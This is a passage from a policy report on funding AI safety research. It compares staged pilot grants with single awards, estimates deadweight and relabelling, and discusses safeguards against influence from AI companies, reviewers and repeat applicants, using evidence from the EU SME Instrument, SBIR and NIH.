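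The small grants of €50,000, meant for feasibility studies, generally had no significant effect, according to the 2020 working paper by Santoleri and colleagues. Only the large grants worked in Europe, whereas in the American energy programme the small awards worked and the large ones did little.

The difference probably comes from what the money bought. The energy department's $150,000 paid for prototypes and engineering tests. The EU's €50,000 paid for up to six months of market analysis, risk assessment and business planning. The Air Force's $50,000 also bought little more than a report, but it came with a possible customer. European firms could also apply for a large grant without winning a small one first, so the programme did not lose its strongest firms between stages. Santoleri and colleagues suggest that the EU's small grants had little effect because of their size and because they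 funded work far from the market.

For AI safety, this means a pilot award should pay for an experiment. A team that wants to detect sabotage by AI models could train one small model with a hidden fault and test one detector on it. A grant to write a roadmap for detecting sabotage would be closer to the European feasibility study.

Under the SME Instrument, firms that scored well enough for a large grant but missed out because the budget had run out received a certificate called the Seal of Excellence, intended to impress other funders. They did no better than other unsuccessful firms, so an AI safety scheme should not expect a "highly commended" list to help applicants who narrowly miss out on a grant.

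The programme had strong effects on firms, but some of its spending may still have been deadweight. In a survey by the European Court of Auditors, 36% of large-grant winners believed private investors could have funded their project, and 17% said they could have used the company's own resources. If all the projects in the 36% would have gone ahead anyway, d is at least 0.36, within the range suggested earlier for university schemes. The auditors found that officials started considering whether a project could get private finance only in 2019, five years after the programme began.

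### Contracts, prizes and other ways to spend the money

Under a **research contract**, the recipient must deliver an agreed result, and the funder normally pays after delivery. Howell and colleagues point out that this protects the funder but leaves a young company to find the cash for the work. They also cite research by Belenzon and Cioaca, which found that contracts draw in private research spending when firms hope for later orders. A contract can leave the method open, since the Air Force's open awards were contracts, as were its specified ones. Contracts suit a government institute that needs a particular tool for its own tests, because the institute will notice if the tool doesn't work. They suit exploratory research less well, because nobody can describe the result in advance.

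Prizes pay only for success. According to Howell and colleagues, they can encourage firms to take risks, but the funder must define the winning technology beforehand and competitors must pay for their own research. Both are serious drawbacks in AI safety. A prize for the best score on a deception benchmark would give teams a reason to train for the benchmark, and a university group with no spare money could not enter. A prize also buys nothing new if it goes to work that a company had already finished. Economic theory by Che and colleagues suggests that a follow-on contract is often a better reward than cash, but this again requires a funder that wants to buy something.

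Long grants to people are better supported by evidence, though it comes from medicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who had ordinary government project grants. The institute supports people rather than projects, for renewable five-year terms, and tolerates early failure. Its scientists published high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. They also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, as one would expect from people taking risks. The institute chose its scientists carefully, so unmeasured talent could explain part of the gap.

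In AI safety, a five-year grant not tied to a project would let a researcher adapt as the technology changes instead of finishing a plan for an obsolete model. It might also keep someone at a university who would otherwise join an AI company. But the funder would have no project to check for relabelling, so it would have to judge the researcher's past work and periodically review whether they still work on safety.

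Access to computing power is the hardest of these to misuse, because a laboratory can't spend it on salaries or furniture. It can still replace computing that the laboratory had planned to buy, and a team can use it to make models more capable. Access helps most when a team has the people and the idea but can't afford the experiments, so the funder should ask what the team would run with twice as much computing. Thinking Machines already offers computing credits, but it hasn't done so for long enough to show how much extra research they cause.

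The last option is to pay for a whole **institute**. £30 million would support about 30 researchers for five years if each cost £200,000 a year, including computing and administration. A new institute can hire for the long term, build shared tools and change direction without a new competition. Its work is additional only if its staff would not otherwise have done safety research. Canada and Germany have funded LawZero this way, but a single institute has no near misses to compare it with. ARIA's cancelled plan to give £18 million to a single nonprofit shows how quickly such a commitment can go out of date.

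### Two designs for the example scheme

The example scheme could spend its £30 million on 60 awards of £500,000. It could instead spend £12 million on 150 pilot awards of £80,000, then use the remaining £18 million to give £1 million each to the best 18. The table compares the two designs, with the assumptions explained below.

| | 60 awards of £500,000 | 150 pilots of £80,000, then 18 awards of £1 million |
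|---|---|---|
| Teams funded | 60 | 150, of which 18 continue |
| Additional safety research | £21.0m | £23.0m |
| Money spent on relabelled work | £7.3m | £5.1m |
| Expert time for review | 3,200 hours | about 5,600 hours |
| Smallest effect that a test of the scheme could reliably detect | 26 points | 17 points, for the pilots |

The additionality figures use the earlier formula, with a quarter of freed money going back into safety. Deadweight is 40% for both the single-stage design and the pilots. It falls to 25% for the £1 million awards, because by then some teams will have found other backers and the funder can ask the rest for up-to-date information. With these figures, the staged design gains £2 million, enough for four awards of £500,000. The gain disappears if deadweight among the pilots is above about 63%, which is possible, since many laboratories could find £80,000 for an experiment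 they really wanted to run.

For relabelling, the calculation applies the 24.2% share that Chen and colleagues estimated for Chinese firms to all money the funder awards based on a written proposal. It assumes that the share halves once reviewers have seen pilot results, because a team can describe a customer-service feature as safety research but will struggle to produce nine months of results about hidden sabotage. The losses from relabelling and deadweight overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money twice.

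These savings depend on somebody reading the results. In the EU programme, four project officers handled around 1,000 small grants a year, and the European Court of Auditors found that they made administrative checks but did not assess the quality of the studies. Reviewing applications cost 8.3% of the money granted in small awards and 0.7% in large ones.

The example scheme would do better than that, because its pilots are larger and a greater share of applicants win. Suppose that under either design, two people each spend an hour on each of the 800 applications. Reviewers in the EU programme said they needed about three hours for a short proposal and five for a long one. With three reviewers per proposal, the single-stage design needs 1,500 hours to judge 100 long proposals. The staged design needs 2,250 hours for 250 short proposals, and another 1,425 for 95 long ones if 37% of pilot teams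 don't apply again. Each shortlisted or second-stage proposal also needs an hour of screening for relabelling. The staged design's extra hours would cost about £180,000 at £75 an hour, or 0.6% of the budget, but finding enough qualified reviewers would be harder than paying them.

The staged design also gives a better test of the scheme, because comparing 150 winners with 100 shortlisted losers gives a larger sample than comparing 60 with 40. But an £80,000 pilot will probably change a team's output less than a £500,000 award, which cancels some of that advantage.

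Delay is the most serious weakness of the staged design. At the US Department of Energy, second-stage money typically arrived nearly two years after the first award. An AI safety team that waited that long would probably lose its researchers. Pilots in the example scheme should last nine months, with applications for the £1 million awards due in month six and decisions made before the pilot money runs out.

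On balance, the staged design is better for experimental work, provided that the funder can keep to this timetable and recruit the reviewers. The funder should reserve perhaps six of the 18 large awards for teams that already have experimental results and can skip the pilot, as European firms could. These teams are also the most likely to have other funders, so the funder should question them most closely about whether they would do the work without a grant. Pilots are a poor fit for mathematicians and economists, because nine months is often too short to show whether a proof will work. The funder could instead give them two or three years of modest support, and judge them on the problem they have chosen and their record of solving others.

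## Limiting the influence of AI companies and reviewers

A two-stage competition needs more judging than a single round, and the people best able to judge AI safety proposals often have a stake in the outcome. Some work for the companies whose models the research will test, and others have trained the applicants or compete with them.

Private interests can distort a grant scheme in six ways. Companies can help choose the research topics, contribute money, or supply models and computing credits that researchers come to depend on. Reviewers can favour friends and mark down rivals. Sponsors can have the right to check results before publication, and staff can move between funders, companies and grantees. Organisations that repeatedly win grants from the same programme can also capture it, but that is a matter for the selection rules.

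### Why a funder would want companies involved

Some safety research depends on cooperation from AI companies. Outsiders can study models whose weights anyone can download, but only the developer can explain how it trained its newest model or let a researcher test a version without the usual safeguards. Companies also see many failures first, and they can act on what researchers find. Cooperating with them has evidently not stopped AISI from finding faults. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. AISI passes the results to the developers, who try to fix the problems and report back.

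Companies also bring money. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million in the Alignment Project. A fifth of the example scheme would be £6 million, or 12 of its 60 awards. If the companies would withdraw unless they had some influence, accepting it is worthwhile as long as it reduces the value of the whole portfolio by less than a fifth. A few slightly skewed awards would not do that much damage, but a skewed list of topics could. This calculation also favours the companies, because they might have given some of the £6 million to outside safety researchers anyway.

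### Who sets priorities and who sees proposals

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes the Alignment Project's research priorities, and according to the project website, seven expert advisers "will guide the direction and research focus". One of them, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won one of the 60 grants. The advisers may not have judged proposals, so the grant need not have involved a conflict of interest. But AISI did not explain in its announcement how it handled the connection, which it could have done in one sentence.

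The funders had more formal power than the advisers. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria, and these reviews feed into the final decisions. Applicants also had to let AISI and its partners process the data in their forms. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were partners when the call opened, so a university team that wanted to expose a weakness in Anthropic's models had to accept that Anthropic might read the plan. AISI has not announced whether either company reviewed applications. The government announced OpenAI's and Microsoft's support on the same day as the awards, so those two companies probably had little say in choosing the first 60 projects.

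The project did keep its final panel independent of the people who had helped shortlisted teams improve their proposals, which was useful because nobody had to judge a plan they had helped to write.

The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026, relies on companies much more heavily. It will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will contribute in kind rather than in cash. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million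 in credits, model access and technical support.

The government has chosen the laboratory's first two tasks, and a scientific advisory committee will draw on academia, industry and the third sector. At the time of the announcement, the government had not named a director or the committee's members. The laboratory will also advise the medicines regulator on AI-designed medicines, a market in which its partners may have a commercial interest. The rules on who may sit on the committee and what members must declare therefore matter more than they would for an ordinary research institute.

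The AI Safety Fund, a private scheme, shows how a grant fund can lose its independence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023 with several philanthropists, through an industry nonprofit called the Frontier Model Forum. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund. A committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers was to advise the institute, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

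Applicants to the AI Safety Fund had better written protections than applicants to the Alignment Project. The fund's 2024 call for proposals, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*, stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not rule out a grant. It listed the criteria for judging proposals, referred to a conflict-of-interest policy, and asked applicants whether the fund could show their proposals to other potential funders.

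Six months later Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund itself. The member companies pay for the Forum through fees, and their representatives oversee it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the board, which includes Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 projects, choosing from applications made while Meridian, an outside organization, ran the fund.

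The AI Safety Fund's awards do not look like an attempt to avoid scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio, which is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Still, a funder that relies on an independent administrator should name the administrator's successor in advance.

| | Alignment Project | AI Biosecurity Lab | AI Safety Fund |
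|---|---|---|---|
| What companies provide | £5.6m from OpenAI, and support from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic | Up to £200m in credits, model access and technical help | Part of a fund of about $12m |
| Who sets priorities | AISI, with outside advisers | The government at first, with an advisory committee to follow | Meridian until 2025, then the Frontier Model Forum |
| Who may read proposals | AISI, its reviewers and every funder | Not yet announced | The fund's evaluators, and other funders if the applicant agrees |

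### What happened when other industries paid for research

Sponsors in other industries have influenced the questions researchers ask and the conclusions they reach. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 39 that concluded it was harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry.

The effect in medicine is smaller and harder to spot. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane combined 75 papers on who pays for studies of drugs and devices. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, but they were as sound as other studies on most standard checks of method. The bias probably came in earlier, when someone chose which products to compare. A company-funded AI safety team could introduce the same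 bias by comparing its sponsor's monitoring tool with a weak rival, and if the team ran the experiment well, an audit of it would find nothing wrong.

Sponsors can also get the answer they want by choosing a researcher who already believes it. In the 1960s, the US sugar industry paid Harvard scientists for a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease and blamed fat. When researchers uncovered the payment in 2016, the industry appeared to have bought the conclusion. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied that the scientists already held that view. Even if the historians are right, the industry's money helped one side of a scientific dispute publish more.

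AI companies have their own preferences about what to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Ilan Strauss and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six universities. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. This suggests that a public scheme that took its topics from the companies would fund work they already do, creating deadweight as well as the problem of capture. The findings do not show that the companies distort the research they fund elsewhere.

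### Topics and pooled money

A funder needs to hear from AI companies about which problems matter, and it can do so without letting them choose the research topics. It can invite written suggestions before the call opens, publish them, and then write the topics itself, so that anyone can compare the two lists. When a suggestion is too sensitive to publish, the funder can publish a short description instead. It could also reserve perhaps a tenth of the budget for questions that developers have little reason to ask, such as whether their published safety tests predict what goes wrong after release.

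Funders can set a research agenda through eligibility rules as well as topics. The first round of the AI Safety Fund went to researchers the fund had approached, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* reports that awards were restricted to research on deployed versions of models. This restriction is practical because outsiders can rarely study an unreleased model, but it also excludes research done early enough for an unfavorable result to stop a launch.

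The usual protection against earmarking is to pool all contributions, but pooling does less than it seems to. Suppose companies contribute £6 million to the example scheme and the government £24 million. If the companies pick 12 projects to fund with their own £6 million, they can add at most 12 that the panel would have left out. If all 12 come from the panel's top 60, they change nothing, because public money covers the other 48. Now suppose the funder pools the £30 million but lets company scientists score every proposal. Their scores can affect any project near the funding line, and afterwards nobody can tell which ones. **Pooling protects a scheme only if contributors also give up the right to score.**

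Companies should not see the proposals either, because a full proposal would reveal to a developer what its critics are planning and give a rival laboratory ideas it could use. The drawback is that the funder loses access to what companies know about unpublished work. A reviewer at OpenAI, for example, might recognise that an experiment has already failed there three times. The funder can recover some of this knowledge by asking companies general questions, such as "Have you tried this type of method for detecting sabotage, and did it work?", without sharing anyone's plan.

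A contributor can also influence a scheme by threatening to leave. The funder can weaken the threat by collecting the money before the call opens and capping the companies' total share. If companies supplied a fifth of the example scheme's budget, it would still fund 48 awards without them. Losing its company contributors would be much harder for the AI Biosecurity Lab, because two-thirds of its announced resources come from two companies.

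Rules within a grant scheme cannot address the influence AI companies gain when ministers want something from them. In *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, the UK government welcomed the prospect of OpenAI investing in its AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres and other AI infrastructure. Officials who run a safety scheme may hesitate to fund research that embarrasses a company their colleagues are trying to attract. Giving the final funding decision to a panel outside the department would help.

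### Models, credits and the right to publish

Announcements usually count credits at face value, which overstates their worth. Suppose a team receives £100,000 of credits for one company's models and would otherwise have spent £30,000 of its own money on those models. The credits free £30,000 for other uses. The remaining £70,000 buys experiments that the team did not think were worth the price. Those experiments may still be useful, but the credits are worth less than £100,000 to the team, and they probably cost the company less than that too.

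Credits also steer research towards the donor's models, because those are free to use. After two years, a team may have built all its software around them. The donor can then change its terms, or retire a model and so make new results impossible to compare with old ones. It may also be able to read the team's queries, which would reveal the research plan that the ban on seeing proposals was meant to protect.

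Before accepting the credits, a funder can ask the company to guarantee in writing that it will keep the same model version available until the project ends, or give six months' notice. The company would also agree not to approve or reject experiments, and to let only its security staff read the logs, to look for misuse. This access matters most in biosecurity, where a company has good reason to check that nobody is using its model to design a pathogen. The funder should also keep some cash, such as 5% (£1.5 million) in the example scheme, so that a team can move to another provider.

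A case from medicine shows why contracts should protect researchers' right to publish. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions, and she found them equivalent. Her contract required the company's consent to publish. She withdrew the paper in 1995, shortly before a journal was due to print it, and it was not published until 1997.

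Some results need a check before release. The AI Safety Fund paid for a set of about 1,000 prompts that test whether AI models can help with bacterial weapons. When the Frontier Model Forum issued its annual report, the set had not yet been published because it was awaiting a risk review. A fair rule would give the AI company concerned 60 days to point out factual errors or security risks. Someone with no financial interest in the company would then decide whether a risk justified delaying publication or removing details, and embarrassment to the company would not be a valid reason for either.

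If a company refuses to open its most sensitive models on these terms, a grantee could run the experiment through AISI, which says on its website that it has priority access to leading models. AISI, rather than the researcher, would then depend on the companies' goodwill, but it has more bargaining power than a university group.

### Reviewers who know the field too well

The economist Danielle Li studied grant decisions at NIH, the US medical research funder, and concluded that excluding everyone close to the applicant's subject from review panels would probably make those decisions worse, even though it would keep out friends and rivals.

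In her model, a reviewer knows more about proposals in their own field but also gains some private satisfaction, B, when one wins funding. The panel wants to fund a proposal only if its quality is above U, the value of spending the money on something else. Bias lowers the quality a reviewer requires before recommending a proposal from U to U − B.

Invented numbers show what follows. Suppose the quality of proposals is spread evenly from 0 to 100, U is 70, and the reviewer can see quality perfectly. If B is 10, the reviewer recommends everything above 60. Those proposals average 80, so the panel should follow the advice even though some of them fall short. If B is 40, the reviewer recommends everything above 30, the average drops to 65, and the panel should ignore the recommendation. For any bias up to 30, the panel's average gain per proposal from following the advice is:

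**Gain = (900 − B²) / 200**

This comes to 4.5 points with no bias, 4 with a bias of 10, and 0 with a bias of 30. A small bias does little harm because it only lets in proposals just below the cutoff. A neutral reviewer who cannot judge quality at all adds nothing, since a typical proposal scores 50 and the panel would be right to reject it.

To find out which effect is larger in practice, Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the panels that judged them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Li instead compared applicants in the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of "permanent" members, who serve for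 four years and have more influence than temporary members.

Each extra permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. For a shortlisted applicant to the example scheme, that would raise the chance from 60% to 62%. But panels were also better at recognising good work when a close reviewer was present. Li could check this even for rejected proposals, because NIH applicants often propose research that is nearly finished and publish it anyway. Ignoring closeness would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2% to 3%. Li (2017) concludes in the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

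AI safety funders have good reasons to be more cautious. NIH panels have 15 to 30 permanent members, so one enthusiast has limited power, but three people might decide whether an alignment proposal is funded. Li also measured quality by publications and citations. If a group of researchers mostly cite each other, the projects they favour will score well on that measure, and the test will miss the kind of capture that a small field should worry about most. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li acknowledged that a field that looks like a club may also put off newcomers. That would be a serious problem for an AI safety scheme that wants to attract economists and cryptographers.

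Closeness can also work against an applicant. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to proposals in a grant competition and found that reviewers gave lower scores to work closer to their own expertise. Experts may see more flaws in a familiar method, or may dislike competitors. The two studies define closeness differently, so their findings can both be true. A funder should not assume that every conflict of interest favours the applicant.

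Reviewers can be biased without any personal connection to an applicant. According to *The Quality of Expertise*, experts are on average too optimistic about their own subject, because people choose to study questions when they expect the work to succeed. Someone who has spent five years trying to read the internal workings of AI models will probably overrate that approach even if they have never met the applicant. Li quotes one NIH reviewer as saying, "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." A conflict register would not catch this bias, but a panel drawn from several schools of thought might.

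The example scheme could add a fourth reviewer to each shortlisted proposal, chosen for closeness to the subject, who writes an assessment and answers the panel's questions but gives no score. Nobody has tested whether this keeps the reviewer's knowledge while removing their bias, and a persuasive expert can sway a panel without voting. At five hours a proposal and £75 an hour, the extra reviews would cost about £37,500.

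The funder should also choose the panel itself. NIH applicants usually knew the permanent members, could suggest a panel, and generally got their first choice. NIH destroyed individual reviewers' scores after each meeting, so nobody could later measure who had favoured whom. A funder that keeps the scores can compare those that close and distant reviewers gave the same proposal. A gap does not prove bias, because the close reviewer may have been right, but the follow-up data on winners and losers will help to show whether that was so.

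Favouritism is harder to hide when there is a published rubric that sets out how many points each quality earns and what a proposal must show to earn them. The Alignment Project publishes five criteria for the first stage, but they are weaker because each funder can use its own. Applicants will tailor their proposals to the rubric, and some excellent projects will fit it badly, so a panel should be free to overrule the total score if it records its reasons.

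### Staff who move between funder, company and grantee

AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI wants people from these companies because they know how AI companies test models and where the companies cut corners. But they may still own shares in a former employer or hope to return to one. An official considering a job at an AI company may be reluctant to fund its fiercest critics.

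A two-year ban on joining an AI company would remove much of the temptation, but it would probably deter many recruits too. One of the institute's computer scientists told The Star that he had chosen it over a technology job in San Francisco, and people with such options may not accept a rule that closes them off. A narrower rule is better for a small scheme. Staff would declare shares, past employers and job discussions, and would take no part in decisions affecting those companies for a year after leaving them. Staff leaving for a company would stop working on the scheme as soon as they accepted the job, and would wait six months on full pay before starting. This would cost £200,000 for four people earning £100,000 a year.

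If the lead researcher joins an AI company before a project ends, the grant, data and code should stay with the university. Otherwise the company could take over a publicly funded study of its own model by hiring the researcher who leads it.

### Philanthropists can capture a scheme too

Philanthropists have less reason than companies to hide bad news about a particular model, but they often have strong views about which risks matter and which methods will work, and a few of them fund much of the field. Researchers who hope for a grant from Coefficient Giving next year may hesitate to argue that its favourite approach has failed, and they may also sit on a public grant panel this year. This can narrow what gets funded even if nobody tells them what to choose.

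Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences all support both the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund, so an applicant turned down by one may find that the other has some of the same backers. The rules on scoring and access to proposals should therefore apply to every outside contributor, and reviewers should declare philanthropic grants as well as company ties.

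### What the safeguards would cost

| Safeguard | Channel it restricts | Cost to the example scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled money, with no scoring rights for contributors | Co-funding | Up to £6m if every company withdraws |
| No company access to proposals | Co-funding, rival reviewers | Less warning that an idea has already failed in private |
| Guaranteed model access and a cash reserve | Dependence on models and credits | £1.5m held back, and some models unavailable |
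| Right to comment on results but not to block them | Publication | Up to 60 days' delay |
| Published rubric | Topics, reviewers | More proposals written to fit the rubric |
| Conflict register | Reviewers, staff moves | About £7,500 for 100 people at an hour each |
| Expert reviewers who advise but don't score | Reviewers | About £37,500 |
| Six months' paid gap before joining a company | Staff moves | About £200,000 for four people |

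Any scheme can afford the register, the rubric and the publication rule. Most of the possible cost comes from refusing contributors a say over awards, which could lose the scheme £6 million at worst. OpenAI's pledge to the Alignment Project, announced on the day of the awards, suggests that some companies will contribute without choosing the projects. The funder should set these terms before it asks for money, because a company that has already pledged £6 million is in a good position to renegotiate them.

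## Choosing among applicants: repeat winners and mass applications

Past winners can capture a grant programme even without help from a sponsor or biased reviewer, because a team has to learn the funder's rules and vocabulary only once. Suppose that takes 20 working days, and writing each proposal takes another 10. A team that applies once spends 30 days, while a team that applies ten times spends 120, or 12 per proposal. If every proposal has the example scheme's 7.5% chance of winning, teams that apply once spend an average of 400 days per award, and teams that apply ten times spend 160.

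Regular applicants can also employ full-time proposal writers. Past awards help to win new ones, since reviewers reasonably treat a completed grant as a sign that a team can deliver. Two equally good teams can therefore receive increasingly unequal funding because one was lucky in the first round.

### The dispute over "SBIR mills"

Critics of the US SBIR programme use the term "SBIR mills" for firms that live on awards and sell little. *Small Business Research Programs* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, identifies 22 firms that each won at least 50 Phase II awards between 2011 and 2020 from SBIR and its smaller sister programme, STTR. These firms made up 0.3% of Phase II winners but received 11% of the awards and 10% of the money, about $2.5 billion. Their median size was 161 employees, compared with six for firms with 15 awards or fewer. Several told GAO that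 they could spread the cost of complying with auditing and cybersecurity rules over many projects, a cost that might keep other firms out.

GAO also calculated a standard index of market concentration, which runs from near 0 to 10,000. The programme scored 11, about what 900 firms of equal size would produce, so no firm dominates it. But the index is a poor guide to whether newcomers can get in.

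Senator Ed Markey, the senior Democrat on the Senate's small business committee, said that 60% of winners over the past five years were first-time winners. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Strengthening the Economic Promise of SBIR and STTR* cites an analysis in which about 80% of the Defense Department's Phase II winners had won before. These figures don't contradict each other, because the second covers only one department and one phase, and a Phase II winner has normally already won a Phase I award.

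In 2025 Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs the committee, proposed to bar any firm that had received more than $75 million over its lifetime. Her office's *INNOVATE Act of 2025* argues that the programme should give start-ups early support, not "a perpetual revenue source". It notes that 25 companies, about half a percent of those in the Defense Department's programme, had received 18% of the funding over a decade, an average of $92 million each. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), opponents replied that these firms had won in open competition and that limiting awards would limit good ideas.

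The programme's legal authority expired on 30 September 2025 while the two sides were still arguing. Work on existing awards continued, but agencies stopped making new ones. Erin Neal, a lobbyist for firms with defence and space awards, said her clients were "running on fumes" (Zhang 2026, *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*). President Trump signed a compromise, P.L. 119-83, on 13 April 2026, more than six months after the lapse began.

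The new law has no lifetime cap, but it requires every agency to limit the number of proposals a firm can submit, starting with fiscal year 2027, which began in October. The text, printed in the Congressional Record as the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), requires the same limit for all firms but lets each agency set it per year, per call or per topic. An agency can waive the limit for urgent topics, up to 5% of its total each year.

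How a department applies its limit matters more than the number it sets. If it publishes 200 topics a year and allows one proposal on each, a firm can still send 200 proposals. Markey said that the Pentagon, which makes the most awards, had assured him it would set its limit per topic, and Neal told Zhang that this matched existing practice. The law may therefore have the least effect at the Pentagon, which prompted most of the complaints.

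### Whether repeat awards reflect skill

The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), by a committee that periodically reviews the programme for Congress, contains the fullest case for frequent winners. Gail Cohen, Maryann Feldman and Scott Stern, who took part in these reviews, argue in Issues in Science and Technology that repeat awards are to be expected when a firm is building up rare skills. A defence supplier has to learn how to work with laboratories, contracting officers and military users, and little of that knowledge is available to a beginner.

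Fairly good evidence supports this view. For awards made between 2012 and 2018, the most experienced firms turned about 60% of their Phase I projects into Phase II, compared with 45% to 50% for other firms. At least one part of the Defense Department removes names and award histories from proposals before review, so reputation can't explain all of their success, although practice in writing proposals might. The National Academies also found that experienced firms had an average of 44 lead researchers on their awards. Such a firm resembles a small research institute, and some of its researchers might never have applied alone.

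The two official reviews seem to disagree on results, but they measured patents differently. GAO looked at individual awards and linked 3.4% of the frequent winners' Phase II awards to a patent, against 4.2% for firms with up to 15 awards and 5.1% for those in between. The National Academies looked at whether each firm had obtained any patents, and found that experienced firms were more likely to have done so. If each award has a 3.4% chance of leading to a patent, a firm with 50 awards has an 82% chance of at least one. Frequent winners can therefore be more likely to have a patent even when each of their awards is less likely to lead to one. Patents are also a weak measure here, since many defence firms prefer secrecy.

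The best-known figure used to defend the programme is that winning firms received more than four dollars in other defence contracts for each dollar of award. Between 2012 and 2020 the Defense Department spent $13.5 billion on SBIR and STTR awards, and the winners received $59.2 billion in those contracts.

**That ratio does not show what the awards added.** It counts every large contract the winners received, including those they would have won anyway. If they would have won $50 billion without the programme, the awards led to $9.2 billion, or 68 cents per dollar awarded. The National Academies compared winners with some 34,000 other firms that did federal research and found winners about 20 percentage points more likely to get defence contracts. The committee describes this as a correlation, and the winners also differed from the other firms in age, location and access to private finance.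 The Air Force study is a better test, and it found a significant effect on later defence contracts only for the open awards. But it covered first-time winners, so it can't rule out that a fifth or tenth award helps.

The committee also warns against reading the ratio as a return on investment, because the $59.2 billion is further public spending. The ratio is also an average, so it doesn't show how results vary among firms. Ernst's office cites a study in which only 6% of the department's SBIR firms received more in follow-on contracts recorded as Phase III than in awards. Agencies record Phase III contracts poorly, so the true share is probably higher.

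For an AI safety funder, a high ratio could even be a warning. A team with four pounds of other income for every pound of grant could more easily pay for the work without the grant. A team that lives entirely on grants would probably stop without them, so its deadweight is low. The risk with such a team is capture, because it may keep proposing whatever the funder likes and produce work that nobody uses. The funder should therefore ask a well-financed repeat winner what the grant adds, and ask a grant-dependent one who has used its last project.

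### Applications written with AI

AI tools make proposals cheaper to write, which ought to help newcomers who can't afford a professional writer. They also make it easy to apply many times. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported that one researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. Since September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from any lead researcher, and it refuses those that AI has substantially written. NIH's *Notice of Information* (2026) announced a separate limit for small firms in April, and NIH replaced it in July, which suggests that the right limit is hard to choose.

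European funders are under similar pressure. The European Commission's 2025 call for Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships drew 17,058 applications, 65% more than the year before. With the same number of fellowships, the success rate falls by about two-fifths. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, because cuts to American science funding probably sent more researchers to Europe.

Policies that respond to AI's effects on review rest on weak direct measurements. Ernst's office proposed limits of three proposals per call and 25 per agency each year, citing a rise in AI-written applications. It gave no count of such applications, and its only source was a 2023 National Science Foundation notice about the use of AI in reviewing.

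If 800 teams each spend 15 days on a proposal for 60 awards, they spend 200 days per award between them. If AI cuts the work to five days per proposal and teams remain willing to spend 200 days per award, applications would rise to 2,400 and the chance of winning would fall to 2.5%. Applicants would save no time overall, and the funder would have three times as much to read. The example scheme probably has too few interested teams to reach 2,400 applications, but faster writing pushes the number up.

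Reviewers also learn less from polished text when anyone can produce it. A panel with 2,400 fluent proposals may fall back on names and past awards, which would again favor repeat winners. It's more useful to check whether a team understands its plan than to guess who wrote it. Three reviewers could question each of the example scheme's 100 shortlisted teams for 20 minutes, which would take 100 hours of reviewers' time.

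### What 800 applications cost

If each of the 800 applicants to the example scheme spends 15 working days writing a full proposal, the applications take 12,000 days in total. The 740 losing teams spend 11,100 of those days. At £400 a day, the 12,000 days cost £4.8 million, equal to 16% of the budget.

At £200,000 a year per researcher, the scheme's £30 million buys about 33,000 working days. Applicants would spend more than a third as much time competing for the money as the winners would spend on research. Some of that time is useful, because planning improves projects and the Swedish study found that even losing applicants moved towards the topic of the call. But much of it comes from the small group of people who could otherwise be doing safety research.

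A two-page first round reduces the cost because only shortlisted teams write a full proposal:

**Days = N × a + S × b**

N is the number of applications, a the days needed for each outline, S the number of shortlisted teams, and b the days needed for each full proposal. With 800 outlines at two days each and 100 full proposals at 15 days each, the total is 3,100 days, a saving of 74%.

A shorter form will attract more applicants, so the table also shows what happens if more people apply. It assumes that two people spend an hour each on a long application and 20 minutes each on an outline.

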